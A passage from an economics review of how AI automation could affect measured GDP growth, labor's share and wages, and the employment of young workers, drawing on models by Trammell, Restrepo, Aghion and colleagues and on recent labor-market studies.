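Trammell accepts that real GDP tracks prosperity well across countries at a given time, between good and bad years, and over a single country's long history, but he argues that these correlations reveal little about which of several possible futures would be better. Suppose the first good grows by 5 percent a year, the second by 2.5 percent, the third by 1.67 percent, and so on. An economy that stops after inventing n goods eventually grows by 5/n percent a year, so each further invention makes people better off but slows growth. Even in such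 a world, rich countries would have more of everything than poor ones, recessions would hurt, and people would live better than their grandparents.

The example requires later inventions to improve more slowly than earlier ones. They might, because researchers who work on more products have less time for each, and producers learn more slowly while they make something in small numbers. But semiconductors are a recent invention and have improved far faster than most older products, as Trammell acknowledges. The examples prove that faster growth can accompany a worse outcome, but they don't show how often that would happen.

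### New goods after full automation

Most arguments that cost disease will restrain an AI economy depend on there being some task that machines can't do, but new goods could keep measured growth low even if machines did everything. A simple 2025 version of this argument has two goods. Robots double the output of the old good every year. The same technological advance has made possible a new good, which now takes 66/67 of all spending and whose output has stopped growing. Because the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, real GDP grows by about 1.5 percent a year. Without the new good, real GDP would have grown by 100 percent a year, even though people would have had less.

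Trammell's more elaborate model allows for the possibility that robots soon speed up production of the new good. Every good eventually becomes free, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already have, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Growth in the output of each good becomes infinite at some date, while growth in real GDP stays constant forever.

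The constant rate depends on how quickly people move from one set of goods to the next. Real GDP in this model would grow by 2 percent a year if everything people now pay for took 200 years to become free, and by 200 percent a year if robots compressed the same sequence into two years. New goods therefore don't hold growth down if AI only speeds up the progress people would have made without it. They do so only if AI also leads people to invent additional goods that are harder to produce in large numbers.

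*Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield, 2023) builds a related model in which households keep moving to better goods as they get richer. Producers cut costs fastest for whatever sells most. When incomes are more equal, households buy more similar things, so costs fall faster for the goods they currently buy and measured growth is higher. But households soon move on to other goods, so the benefit of those lower costs doesn't last. Living standards rise at the same rate in equal and unequal economies, even though measured growth differs.

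Trammell still regards explosive growth as a natural result of full automation. Output's yearly growth rate would be the saving rate times the number of robots each robot could build in a year. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he takes that as a lower bound on what technology could eventually achieve. Growth would then be a million to ten million times faster than today. Growth that fast couldn't last long on Earth, because if electricity use kept pace, it would reach the limit set by sunlight within a year.

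He is very unsure of this figure. He sees about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, some aspects of governance or the human touch, keeps growth below ten times today's rate. Even if machines produce everything, or enough good substitutes for what they don't produce, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate. Overall, he sees a one-in-two chance that it never does. These are personal guesses, but they come from an economist who expects full automation and finds most arguments for a permanent limit on growth unconvincing.

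Some of the limits on his list would be strange reasons to call an economy stagnant. A government could make measured growth explosive by banning the renting of beaches and all paid human work, including string quartet performances. Spending would then shift to goods that machines can make in ever larger quantities, but people would be worse off.

### How large the errors have been

Economists have estimated how much changing preferences distort American growth figures, and the errors so far look modest. In the official figures that Baqaee and Burstein start from, total factor productivity rose by 60 percent between 1947 and 2014. It would have risen by 78 percent if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1947, so the shift toward slow industries lowered growth by 18 percentage points. But official figures weight the productivity gains of the 1950s by what people bought in the 1950s.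 If people now spend more on health care because they are richer or older, a measure based on their present preferences has to give slow progress in health care more weight throughout the period. If such changes explain the whole shift between industries, productivity rose by only 47 percent, and cost disease lowered growth by 31 points rather than 18.

Official growth is too high here, whereas in the string-quartet example it was too low. This error is also an upper estimate, since price changes explain part of the shift. In *Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences*, Jaravel and Lashkari (2024) also find that official figures are too high. Using 2019 prices as the base, they estimate that American growth between 1955 and 2019 was 0.18 percentage points a year lower than the official figures show. Spending patterns changed slowly in those decades. They would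 change much faster if AI made people ten times richer in 30 years, and the errors could be far larger.

Poor measurement of quality may matter more than either correction. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT economists used AI to read millions of product listings in Sears catalogs. Measured with existing price indexes, American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990, or about 2.6 percent a year. After adjusting for better quality, the economists found that it grew 39-fold, or about 4.2 percent a year. If services improved less than this, the price of goods fell further relative to services than official figures show, and cost disease was stronger.

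### What GDP still measures well

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) compares GDP with a broader index that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. The two are highly correlated across countries, but the differences can be large. Western Europe is much closer to American living standards on the broader index than on GDP, while the emerging economies of Asia have caught up less. The Cato Institute, which campaigns for free markets, defends GDP as an imperfect but reliable baseline for living standards.

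GDP also works well for tracking recessions, because the list of available goods hardly changes from year to year. And governments collect taxes and pay debts in current dollars, so the spending shares behind GDP matter for public budgets whether or not real growth tracks well-being. The objections apply mainly to long forecasts. A forecast of 2 percent growth in 2060 is little help in judging how people will live without a description of what they will be buying.

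### Alternatives

Some economists want to count benefits that official statistics leave out. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that includes the benefits of new and free goods, such as Facebook and smartphone cameras, valued by offering people money to give them up. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and four colleagues, applies a similar method to chatbots. In March 2026, American users wanted an average of $124.50 to go without them for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of GDP. The median user wanted only $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots very highly account for most of the total. A later update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, though the number of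 users kept growing.

Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that the 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts treats AI as a separate type of asset. They warn that statisticians will still struggle to value AI investment and to measure changes in the quality of services. Trammell points out that even with perfect data on free goods and quality, measured growth would still depend on the order in which goods improved.

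Trammell and Jones avoid that problem by using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,370 for a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $13.7 million, the figure that the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. It equals the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the satisfaction they would get from one more dollar. Interest rates reveal how quickly the value of an extra dollar is falling, so

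growth in lifetime satisfaction = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the baseline estimate is 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7, or 2.3 percent a year, which implies a sevenfold increase. Another way of estimating the value of life gives a fivefold increase, and conventional calculations based on consumption give about a doubling.

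The method needs no price index or list of goods, but its results are sensitive to small errors in its inputs. An error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the estimated growth rate by one point. If the correct interest rate is four points above the rate on short-term government debt, the method implies that lifetime satisfaction has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the baseline estimate in Trammell and Jones's preliminary slides is a fall of about a fifth between 1980 and 2024, which is hard to believe given longer lives and better products.

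Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP and would choose a measure to suit the question. Energy use measures how fast the economy is consuming physical resources, and an improved version of the value-of-life method could track well-being. He would keep real GDP as a rough guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, provided people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

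## Jobs, wages and labor's share of income

Real GDP doesn't show who receives the income. In the task models, labor's share can end up at 100 percent, about two thirds or zero, even though machines take over most of today's work in every case. The outcome depends on whether machines ever automate the last human tasks, and how fast. A high labor share doesn't guarantee high pay, because the economy may have nearly stopped growing.

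### Three long-run outcomes

In Aghion and colleagues' model, automation raises capital's share of income, and a growing stock of machines lowers it:

capital's share / labor's share = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) / (K/L)^((1 − σ)/σ)

β is the automated share of tasks and K/L is capital per worker. At σ = 0.5, the right side is the square of β/(1 − β), divided by capital per worker. If firms cut the human share of tasks from 2 percent to 1 percent, β/(1 − β) roughly doubles, from 49 to 99, which by itself would raise the ratio about fourfold. If capital per worker also grows fourfold, the two effects cancel. They cancel in this way when firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and people save enough to build the machines. Capital's share of income settles at around one third, and workers keep the rest even as their share of tasks shrinks toward zero.

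If machines keep improving but never take over some tasks, capital's share of income shrinks, because better machines have the same effect in the formula as more machines. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation with permanent human tasks, capital's share falls to zero. If machines instead take over every task in finite time, capital's share rises to 100 percent and labor's falls to zero. Labor's share also ends at zero in Restrepo's model, though people keep working.

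| Long-run case | Labor's share | Growth of wages | Where people work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks never automated (Jones and Tonetti) | 100% | 0.2–0.5% a year | In the few tasks machines can't do, such as some care and negotiation |
| A constant fraction of remaining tasks automated each year (Aghion and colleagues) | about 2/3 | 2% a year at θ = 1%, σ = 0.5 | In an ever smaller set of tasks, with more people in each |
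| Compute can do all work (Restrepo) | 0% | none, unless technology also improves | Alongside machines in essential work, or in supplementary work |

Labor's share could also settle in between if new work for people keeps appearing. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share dips as AI spreads, then levels off at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear or about 60 percent if new tasks offset automation. The model assumes the strength of that offset, so these figures illustrate how new tasks could affect labor's share and aren't forecasts.

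### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls this knowledge artificial general intelligence (AGI). For physical work, "compute" also includes the energy that machines need.

He then divides work into two kinds. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires people or machines to do ever more of it, or its price to rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and policing. A task is supplementary if output can grow forever while the task's quantity and price both stay bounded. Besides the arts and hospitality, he suggests design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps of academic economists.

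This definition of a bottleneck is broader than that of a weak link. In a model with a constant σ, a task in fixed supply becomes more and more valuable as everything else grows, even if σ is greater than 1. The task therefore counts as a bottleneck even when output could grow without it.

All bottleneck tasks are eventually automated. If people alone did one of them while compute expanded all the others, its price would rise without limit. The compute needed to replace a person would stay finite, so automating the task would eventually be cheaper than paying people to do it. Supplementary work can remain human because its price may never rise that far.

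Restrepo argues that this is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage. In the classic two-country example, only one country has to specialize in what it does relatively best. If the other is very large, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. In trade between people and machines, the AI economy is the large country, because it eventually becomes very large compared with the human one.

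In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace athletes. But they also show that his growth result holds under a weaker premise. Machines only have to do enough tasks for output to grow without limit, provided that the tasks left to people are supplementary. If one of the human tasks were a bottleneck, the case with permanent weak links would apply instead.

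### Why compute caps wages

Suppose each unit of output takes one hour of accounting and one hour of nursing, in fixed proportions, and the economy has 100 workers who can do either job. Replacing an hour of accounting takes one unit of compute, and replacing an hour of nursing takes ten.

Without compute, half the workers do each job and output is 50. The first units of compute go into accounting, where they replace the most labor, and accountants become nurses. Once the economy has 100 units of compute, everyone is a nurse and output is 100. Any further growth requires more nursing, so compute has to do some of that too. Each extra unit of output now takes 11 units of compute, one for accounting and ten for nursing, which gives

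output = (compute + 1,000)/11.

The 1,000 is the compute that 100 nurses save, at ten units each. Before this point, extra compute was useful only as long as workers could move into nursing. Now labor and compute contribute separately, and their contributions add up. Restrepo proves that this holds for any production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output. If some supplementary work stays human, it adds a further, limited amount.

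Each unit of compute now earns 1/11 of a unit of output. A nurse's work would otherwise take ten units of compute, so a nurse earns 10/11. No employer would pay more, because compute could do the same work for that price. Wages don't fall to zero, because compute is scarce and has other uses.

| Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 50 | 100% |
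| 50 | 75 | 0.50 | 50 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 0.91 | 91 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 91 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 9,182 | 0.91 | 91 | 1% |

If no amount of compute could replace a nurse, nursing would be a permanent weak link in the same example. Output would stop growing at 100, accounting would be almost free, and labor's share of income would be 100 percent instead of nearly zero. Yet the wage would be 1, only a tenth higher than if compute could replace nurses. The two outcomes differ mainly in the income of whoever owns the compute. If compute could replace nurses and workers owned 10,000 units of it in equal parts, each would have an income of 10, most of it from compute. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, as ways to share the gains.

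The cap also applies to wages in supplementary work, because firms would automate the work if wages exceeded the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers. People keep doing this work because many are available and their pay is too low to justify using compute. These jobs can be stable, but in this model their pay can't keep rising indefinitely.

Restrepo estimates that matching one person takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, compute would have to grow between 4,000-fold and 4-million-fold to match four billion workers, which would take between nine and 17 years at the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. Labor's share could then be at most half, but only if AI had also learned to do all bottleneck work by then.

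### Growth driven by compute

Once machines do all bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as compute, and no other technical progress is necessary. If compute also does the scientific work, growth is faster:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/b),

where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the notation of the semi-endogenous models, b corresponds to 1 − φ, so φ = −2 gives b = 3. If compute grows by 30 percent a year, technology then improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 40 percent. This can continue even with a shrinking population, because research no longer depends on the number of people.

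Better technology also makes each worker more productive. Restrepo's equations imply that production workers' wages would grow at the same rate as technology, or 10 percent a year in this example. Labor's share would still fall to zero, because output would grow by 40 percent a year. The flat wages in the table therefore apply to an economy that only adds compute. In an economy with automated science, wages could rise rapidly even as labor's share fell almost to zero.

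Growth stays bounded here because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a steady rate. Thompson and colleagues object that this assumption hides some of the most important economics, and urge researchers to model how the economy produces compute. If producers in the example spent a constant share of output on compute, the growth of both compute and output would speed up.

Growth in compute could also slow. According to Thompson and colleagues, annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient chips. If progress in both algorithms and chips faded, more compute would cost proportionally more, and people could remain cheaper than machines for many tasks that machines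 could do. AI computing is still growing rapidly, but companies can't increase their spending on chips faster than their income forever.

### Do workers gain?

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AI economy are at least as high as they were before any automation by AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they could produce as people did before and earn their old wages. If their total pay in the AI economy were lower than that, moving them would raise total output. That is impossible because a competitive market already makes output as large as possible. The result applies only to total wages, so a particular worker's skill may still lose most of its value.

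It also requires labor and compute to be the only scarce inputs. If production needs land, people in the zone without AI have to outbid the AI economy for it. Suppose machines can do all human work, landowners initially receive 5 percent of income, and new machines raise the combined supply of workers and machines tenfold. Wages then fall by 11 percent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and the other inputs is one, and by 52 percent if it is 0.5.

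Restrepo notes that wages and the income from land and other scarce inputs must still rise in total, so the owners of those inputs gain more than workers lose. Workers who own none of them are still worse off. He expects AI to ease these scarcities by expanding the supply of land and energy.

Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the example with nurses, a worker earns 0.5 without compute and 1 when compute can do the accounting but not the nursing. When nursing becomes automatable, the wage falls to 0.91. If replacing a nurse took only two units of compute, the wage would fall to 0.67. Workers would still earn more than they did before AI, but less than they did under partial automation.

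They also doubt that doubling labor and compute would always double output, because some materials, such as rare earth minerals, may stay scarce. Restrepo's production function covers what people want as well as how firms produce, and people shift their spending as they get richer. Some people may also want to work for its own sake. The owners of AI could become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute, and then the proof would no longer apply.

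Even without these complications, wages can rise while labor's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives separate conditions for wages and labor's share to fall in a model with labor, AI and physical capital. More AI lowers labor's share if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, is above one. But it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is one third, wages fall only when σ is above three, so for any σ between one and three, more AI raises wages while reducing labor's share.

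### Scarce skills and open jobs

When people can't change jobs, wages can be far from the average. Suppose half the workers in the example can only do accounting and the other half can only nurse. If compute does the accounting but can't nurse, output stays at 50, each nurse earns 1 and accountants earn almost nothing. When everyone could nurse, output was 100 and everyone earned 1. Letting accountants become nurses therefore doubles output and the average wage without reducing what nurses earn.

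Once machines can also nurse, pay depends on how much compute a person's work saves. A nurse earns 0.91 and an accountant 0.09, because replacing an hour of nursing takes ten times as much compute. A long education doesn't raise pay if machines can do what it taught with little compute. In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, so a person who could only do office work would earn a ten-millionth of a builder's wage once machines could do both. The ratio is illustrative, but the example shows how far automation could reverse today's pay differences.

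Partial automation can also lower pay by making a job easier to enter. Thompson and colleagues point out that wages have tended to fall when machines have taken over mainly the most expert parts of a job. For example, if AI makes the difficult diagnoses and leaves routine conversations with patients, many more people can do the remaining work. If AI takes over the routine parts instead, the job may employ fewer people but pay them better.

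In Restrepo's model, how smoothly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, wages adjust gradually. Total wages rise throughout, although pay for a particular skill falls for a time while machines take over some of its tasks. If the limit is not knowing how to automate a task, wages can rise or fall suddenly. People whose skills are the last to be automated may earn large premiums, but their pay always falls once machines can do the last task that required those skills.

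Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because some tasks need far more compute than others. Workers choosing a career then face a risk that is hard to insure against. Wages for the skill that pays best just before it is automated may fall the most afterwards.

### Passing on expertise

In the task models so far, people's skills either stay constant or improve along with general knowledge. In practice, young professionals learn much of their work from experienced colleagues, and the routine tasks they do offset part of the cost of training them. If machines take over those tasks, the economy could lose some of its future experts.

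*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) revises a 2025 model of how this could lower growth. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert needs several novices to complete a project, and each novice acquires the skill of the expert they work for. Since there are only as many novices as experts, the best experts train several successors each and the weakest find no novices. The weakest experts' way of working disappears, and the average skill of experts rises from one generation to the next.

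In the long run, growth per generation is

(novices per active expert)ᵏ − 1,

where k is between zero and one, and is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's example, each active expert has 1.7 novices and k is 0.5. About 41 percent of experts train nobody, and output grows by 30 percent per generation. Suppose machines then take over more of the routine tasks, so that an expert needs only 1.2 novices. Only 17 percent of experts now go without novices, and growth falls to about 10 percent per generation.

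Output at first jumps by 68 percent, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can run projects. But growth is slower, so this advantage gradually disappears, and after three generations output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. The number of novices in work stays the same throughout, but some of them learn from less skilled experts and later pass on weaker skills.

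Novices would pay to train under the best experts, but they have no savings, and banks won't lend against knowledge they can't seize or check. Since wages can't fall below zero, experts ignore part of the future value of training when they decide whether to automate. Automation can therefore reduce total welfare if people care enough about future generations.

Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and train more novices in total. Technologies that create new work for novices raise growth too, and automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm. AI might also teach some of this knowledge directly.

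The baseline model almost certainly exaggerates the damage, because it leaves out research, so copying the best experts is the only source of growth. The evidence is better for the mechanism than for its size. A study cited by Ide found that young software engineers at a large American company received more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues. But nobody has yet tracked where novices go after AI takes over the work they would have done.

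The loss of training matters most in an economy with permanent weak links, where the long-run growth rate would fall directly if people improved more slowly. It would matter much less in Restrepo's model.

### Employment since 2022

The best-known evidence that employers now need fewer novices comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

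Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Experienced workers gained jobs in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

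Ide's model would predict this pattern if AI replaces novices and complements experts. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

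Other studies of hiring in the United States and Britain have had similar results, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The Canadian evidence is weaker. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was slower among employees under 30, as Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes, but also among people without a bachelor's degree. Mehdi and Frenette say that AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions could all have contributed to these trends.

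The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but job losses in those occupations have not risen relative to others. The American pattern is similar. But Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, show that the weakness in Canada's youth labor market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 percent by mid-2026. Few teenagers hold the professional jobs that AI is said to be replacing, so something else must explain much of their difficulty.

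The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI. Over the next three years, firms expect higher productivity and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their prices. If these expectations proved correct and wages didn't rise to match productivity, profits would take a larger share of income. However, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because firms still use it only modestly.

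Care work has held up better than office work exposed to AI. The journalist Derek Thompson reports in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that in the 2025 version of the ADP study, employment was steady or rising in less exposed jobs such as home health aide. Baumol would have expected labor to move toward such work, but an aging population would need more care even without AI. Job growth in care also doesn't show that humans will keep doing the work, because the growth would look the same now even if robots learned to do it in 2045.

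None of this evidence can yet distinguish between the long-run outcomes, because income shares can start out the same in all of them, as Jones and Tonetti's growth paths can. In the example with accountants and nurses, the first 50 units of compute lower labor's share from 100 to 67 percent, whether or not machines can ever do nursing. Wages in the jobs hardest to automate would be more informative than total employment. If pay in those jobs kept rising long after machines could do the work, Restrepo's cap on wages would be wrong or very high. If pay stopped rising once compute became a cheaper alternative, the cap would have started to limit it.

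## What could end the bounded-growth path

Growth stays bounded in the task models because tasks are complements, machines spread gradually, and some scarce human work remains in production or research. Relaxing these assumptions doesn't always make growth explode. For example, faster automation alone makes growth rapid but constant. Automating research is more likely to end bounded growth, because better machines can then help develop even better ones faster.

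### A speed limit for automation

In the 2019 goods model, growth equals θ/(1 − σ) until automation outruns saving (θ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year). Aghion and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote without giving a number, but a formula under one of their charts supplies it. In the long run,

capital's share = ((growth rate + depreciation rate)/saving rate)^((1 − σ)/σ).

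If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the share reaches one when growth reaches 15 percent. Balanced growth therefore requires θ/(1 − σ) to stay below 15 percent a year. Above that, machines do nearly everything, output depends only on the number of machines, and that number grows by the amount saved minus the amount that wears out.

| Remaining tasks automated each year (θ) | Long-run growth of output | Capital's share of income | Growth of wages |
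|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 35% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| 7.5% | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| 10% | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 15% | 15% | 100% | 0% |

*σ = 0.5, saving 20 percent, depreciation 5 percent, other technology constant.*

Workers' share of income vanishes once θ passes 7.5 percent, but according to the model's equations, their pay keeps rising until θ reaches 15 percent. If firms tried to automate faster than that, wages would fall until a worker cost no more than a machine, and the firms would lose their reason to automate.

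The 15 percent ceiling assumes that one machine makes one unit of output. When growth is 2 percent, this assumption gives capital a realistic 35 percent of income at σ = 0.5, but only 9 percent at σ = 0.3. Lowering the machines' productivity enough to restore the 35 percent share at σ = 0.3 reduces the ceiling to 6 percent growth, which the economy reaches when the automation rate θ is 4.2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that rate at 1.7 percent a year in American private business. Ending balanced growth would take about two and a half times that rate at σ = 0.3, or more than four times that rate at σ = 0.5.

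The ceiling on growth rises if people save more or each machine produces more. The growth of at least 30 percent a year that Bayesian Investor expects by 2040 would require people to save 35 percent of output, or each machine to produce 75 percent more.

If machines do everything and also keep improving by 2 percent a year, the growth rate rises without limit, though it is finite at every date. It starts at 17 percent, reaches 37 percent after 35 years and 77 percent after 70.

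### Who pays for the machines

Automation could also reduce the savings that finance it, because workers who lose income save less. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when automation can continue without workers' savings. They add "artificial labour" to the usual inputs, meaning AI that does employees' work but can be owned and multiplied by investors like machinery. Automation reaches "breakaway" when savings from physical capital and artificial labour income cover all the investment that further automation needs.

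Suppose output is 100, owners receive 40 and save 30 percent of it, and continued automation requires investment of 15. Owners save only 12, so workers must supply the other 3. More automation then lowers output to 98 but raises the owners' income to 53 and the required investment to 15.5. Owners now save 15.9, enough to fund further automation themselves even though the economy produces less. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen, because a shift of income toward people who save more can outweigh a loss of output. Breakaway lasts only if each further step of automation raises the owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the required investment.

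Breakaway is a condition on finance, so it doesn't by itself imply fast growth. It matters for the speed limit because an economy in which owners receive most of the income may save far more than 20 percent of it. But Edhan and Hellman assume that human and artificial labor are substitutes, with σ above one. If people keep some essential tasks and σ is low, the owners may have a lot of savings but few worthwhile investments.

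### Easier substitution

When σ is below one, a fixed supply of human labor caps output unless machines keep taking over the remaining tasks. At σ = 1 the cap disappears, and Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then explode without full automation. If 1 percent more ideas raises productivity by 1 percent, the condition in their model is

automated share of research / (human share of production × (1 − φ)) > 1,

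where φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. At the φ of −2 that Jones and Tonetti use, growth explodes once machines account for more than 75 percent of both research and production. (The published proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected.)

When σ is above one, labor isn't essential. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) tests whether the economy is heading for such an outcome. His 2017 draft identifies substitutability as the key question. *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post on an early version of the work, describes a simulation in which σ between labor and information capital is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year. Growth accelerates as capital's share of income gradually rises, even though innovation never speeds up.

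The process is slow at first. If the effective supply of capital grows 10 percent a year faster than that of labor, the ratio of capital's income to labor's grows by 2 percent a year at σ = 1.25. Starting from a third, capital's share would take 35 years to reach a half and about 145 years to reach 90 percent.

Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as a singularity approaches, and in the early version of his paper the data contradicted four of them. Two signs that are easy to check are faster productivity growth and a rise in capital's share of income toward 100 percent. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing and concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

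More recent data give little reason to reverse Nordhaus's result. American total factor productivity grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, and capital's share in private business rose by seven percentage points between 1950 and 2023. But his tests can detect an acceleration only after it has reached the national accounts. They are good evidence that information technology had not caused explosive growth by the time he wrote, but much weaker evidence about the effect of automating research with AI, which began later.

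### Tasks that machines never take over

Even with σ below one, the supply of labor limits output only if some tasks are never automated. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which firms accumulate both data and capital, and both lead to the automation of more tasks. Labor and capital may be complements at any moment, but as automation spreads, machines' ability to replace people within each task becomes more important than the complementarity between tasks. Output in this economy becomes infinite in finite time, even though data have diminishing returns and machines wear out.

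Robots that build robots and the repeal of staffing rules would each reduce the number of tasks that permanently require humans. But Aghion and colleagues point out that the task holding back growth needn't be a human one. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the 1940s and 2016, while power plants improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits on efficiency. Even if machines do every task, better technology elsewhere eventually adds little if one essential process can barely improve. People could still build more power plants, so growth could continue through investment.

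### Research as a slow sector

Aghion and colleagues apply the task model to research as well. People and machines share the research tasks, and the flow of new ideas depends on all of them. If machines take over some tasks once and then stop, research output rises but long-run growth doesn't. If they take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, ideas grow at the rate

(θ/(1 − σ) + growth in the number of researchers)/(1 − φ).

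With θ at 1 percent, σ at 0.5, φ at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the rate is 4 percent a year. The researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them.

The formula also holds only if machines become plentiful relative to the work they take over. In the simplest version, where people make all the goods, a positive φ ensures this. With φ at −2 and a constant population, the economy would accumulate machines too slowly to do the automated research, and growth would fade. Even fully automating research wouldn't cause explosive growth in that version unless φ were positive. AI might overcome the limits of a researcher's memory and reading time, but Aghion and colleagues argue that it wouldn't change which ideas there are to discover.

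Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much AI could speed up progress in a single field with a fixed research budget. Machines and other non-labor inputs take about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, progress would speed up 2.25-fold at σ = 0.5. If AI could do only half of what those inputs do, because the rest were telescopes, chemicals and buildings, the gain would be 1.44-fold. Automating more of the human tasks raises the limit much further, as the table shows. Jones mainly uses σ = 0.5, and the table's other columns apply his formula to different values.

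| Human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 48 | 225 | 3,375 |

*All machines infinitely productive, including those that do no AI work.*

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of the human tasks, however intelligent the machines are. If they took over 60 percent, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if they took over 80 percent, about ten times. These figures are for the immediate speed-up. Later gains are smaller if ideas get harder to find.

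The choice of σ = 0.5 comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the median was roughly that value. The study measured how well teammates of different ability make up for each other, so it is indirect evidence about machines.

Slow sectors elsewhere in the economy also limit how much faster research in some fields can raise total growth, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Suppose productivity grows by 12 percent a year in half of the economy and 1.2 percent in the other half. Total growth starts at 6.6 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves (σ) is 0.5, growth falls to about 3 percent after 30 years as spending moves to the slow half.

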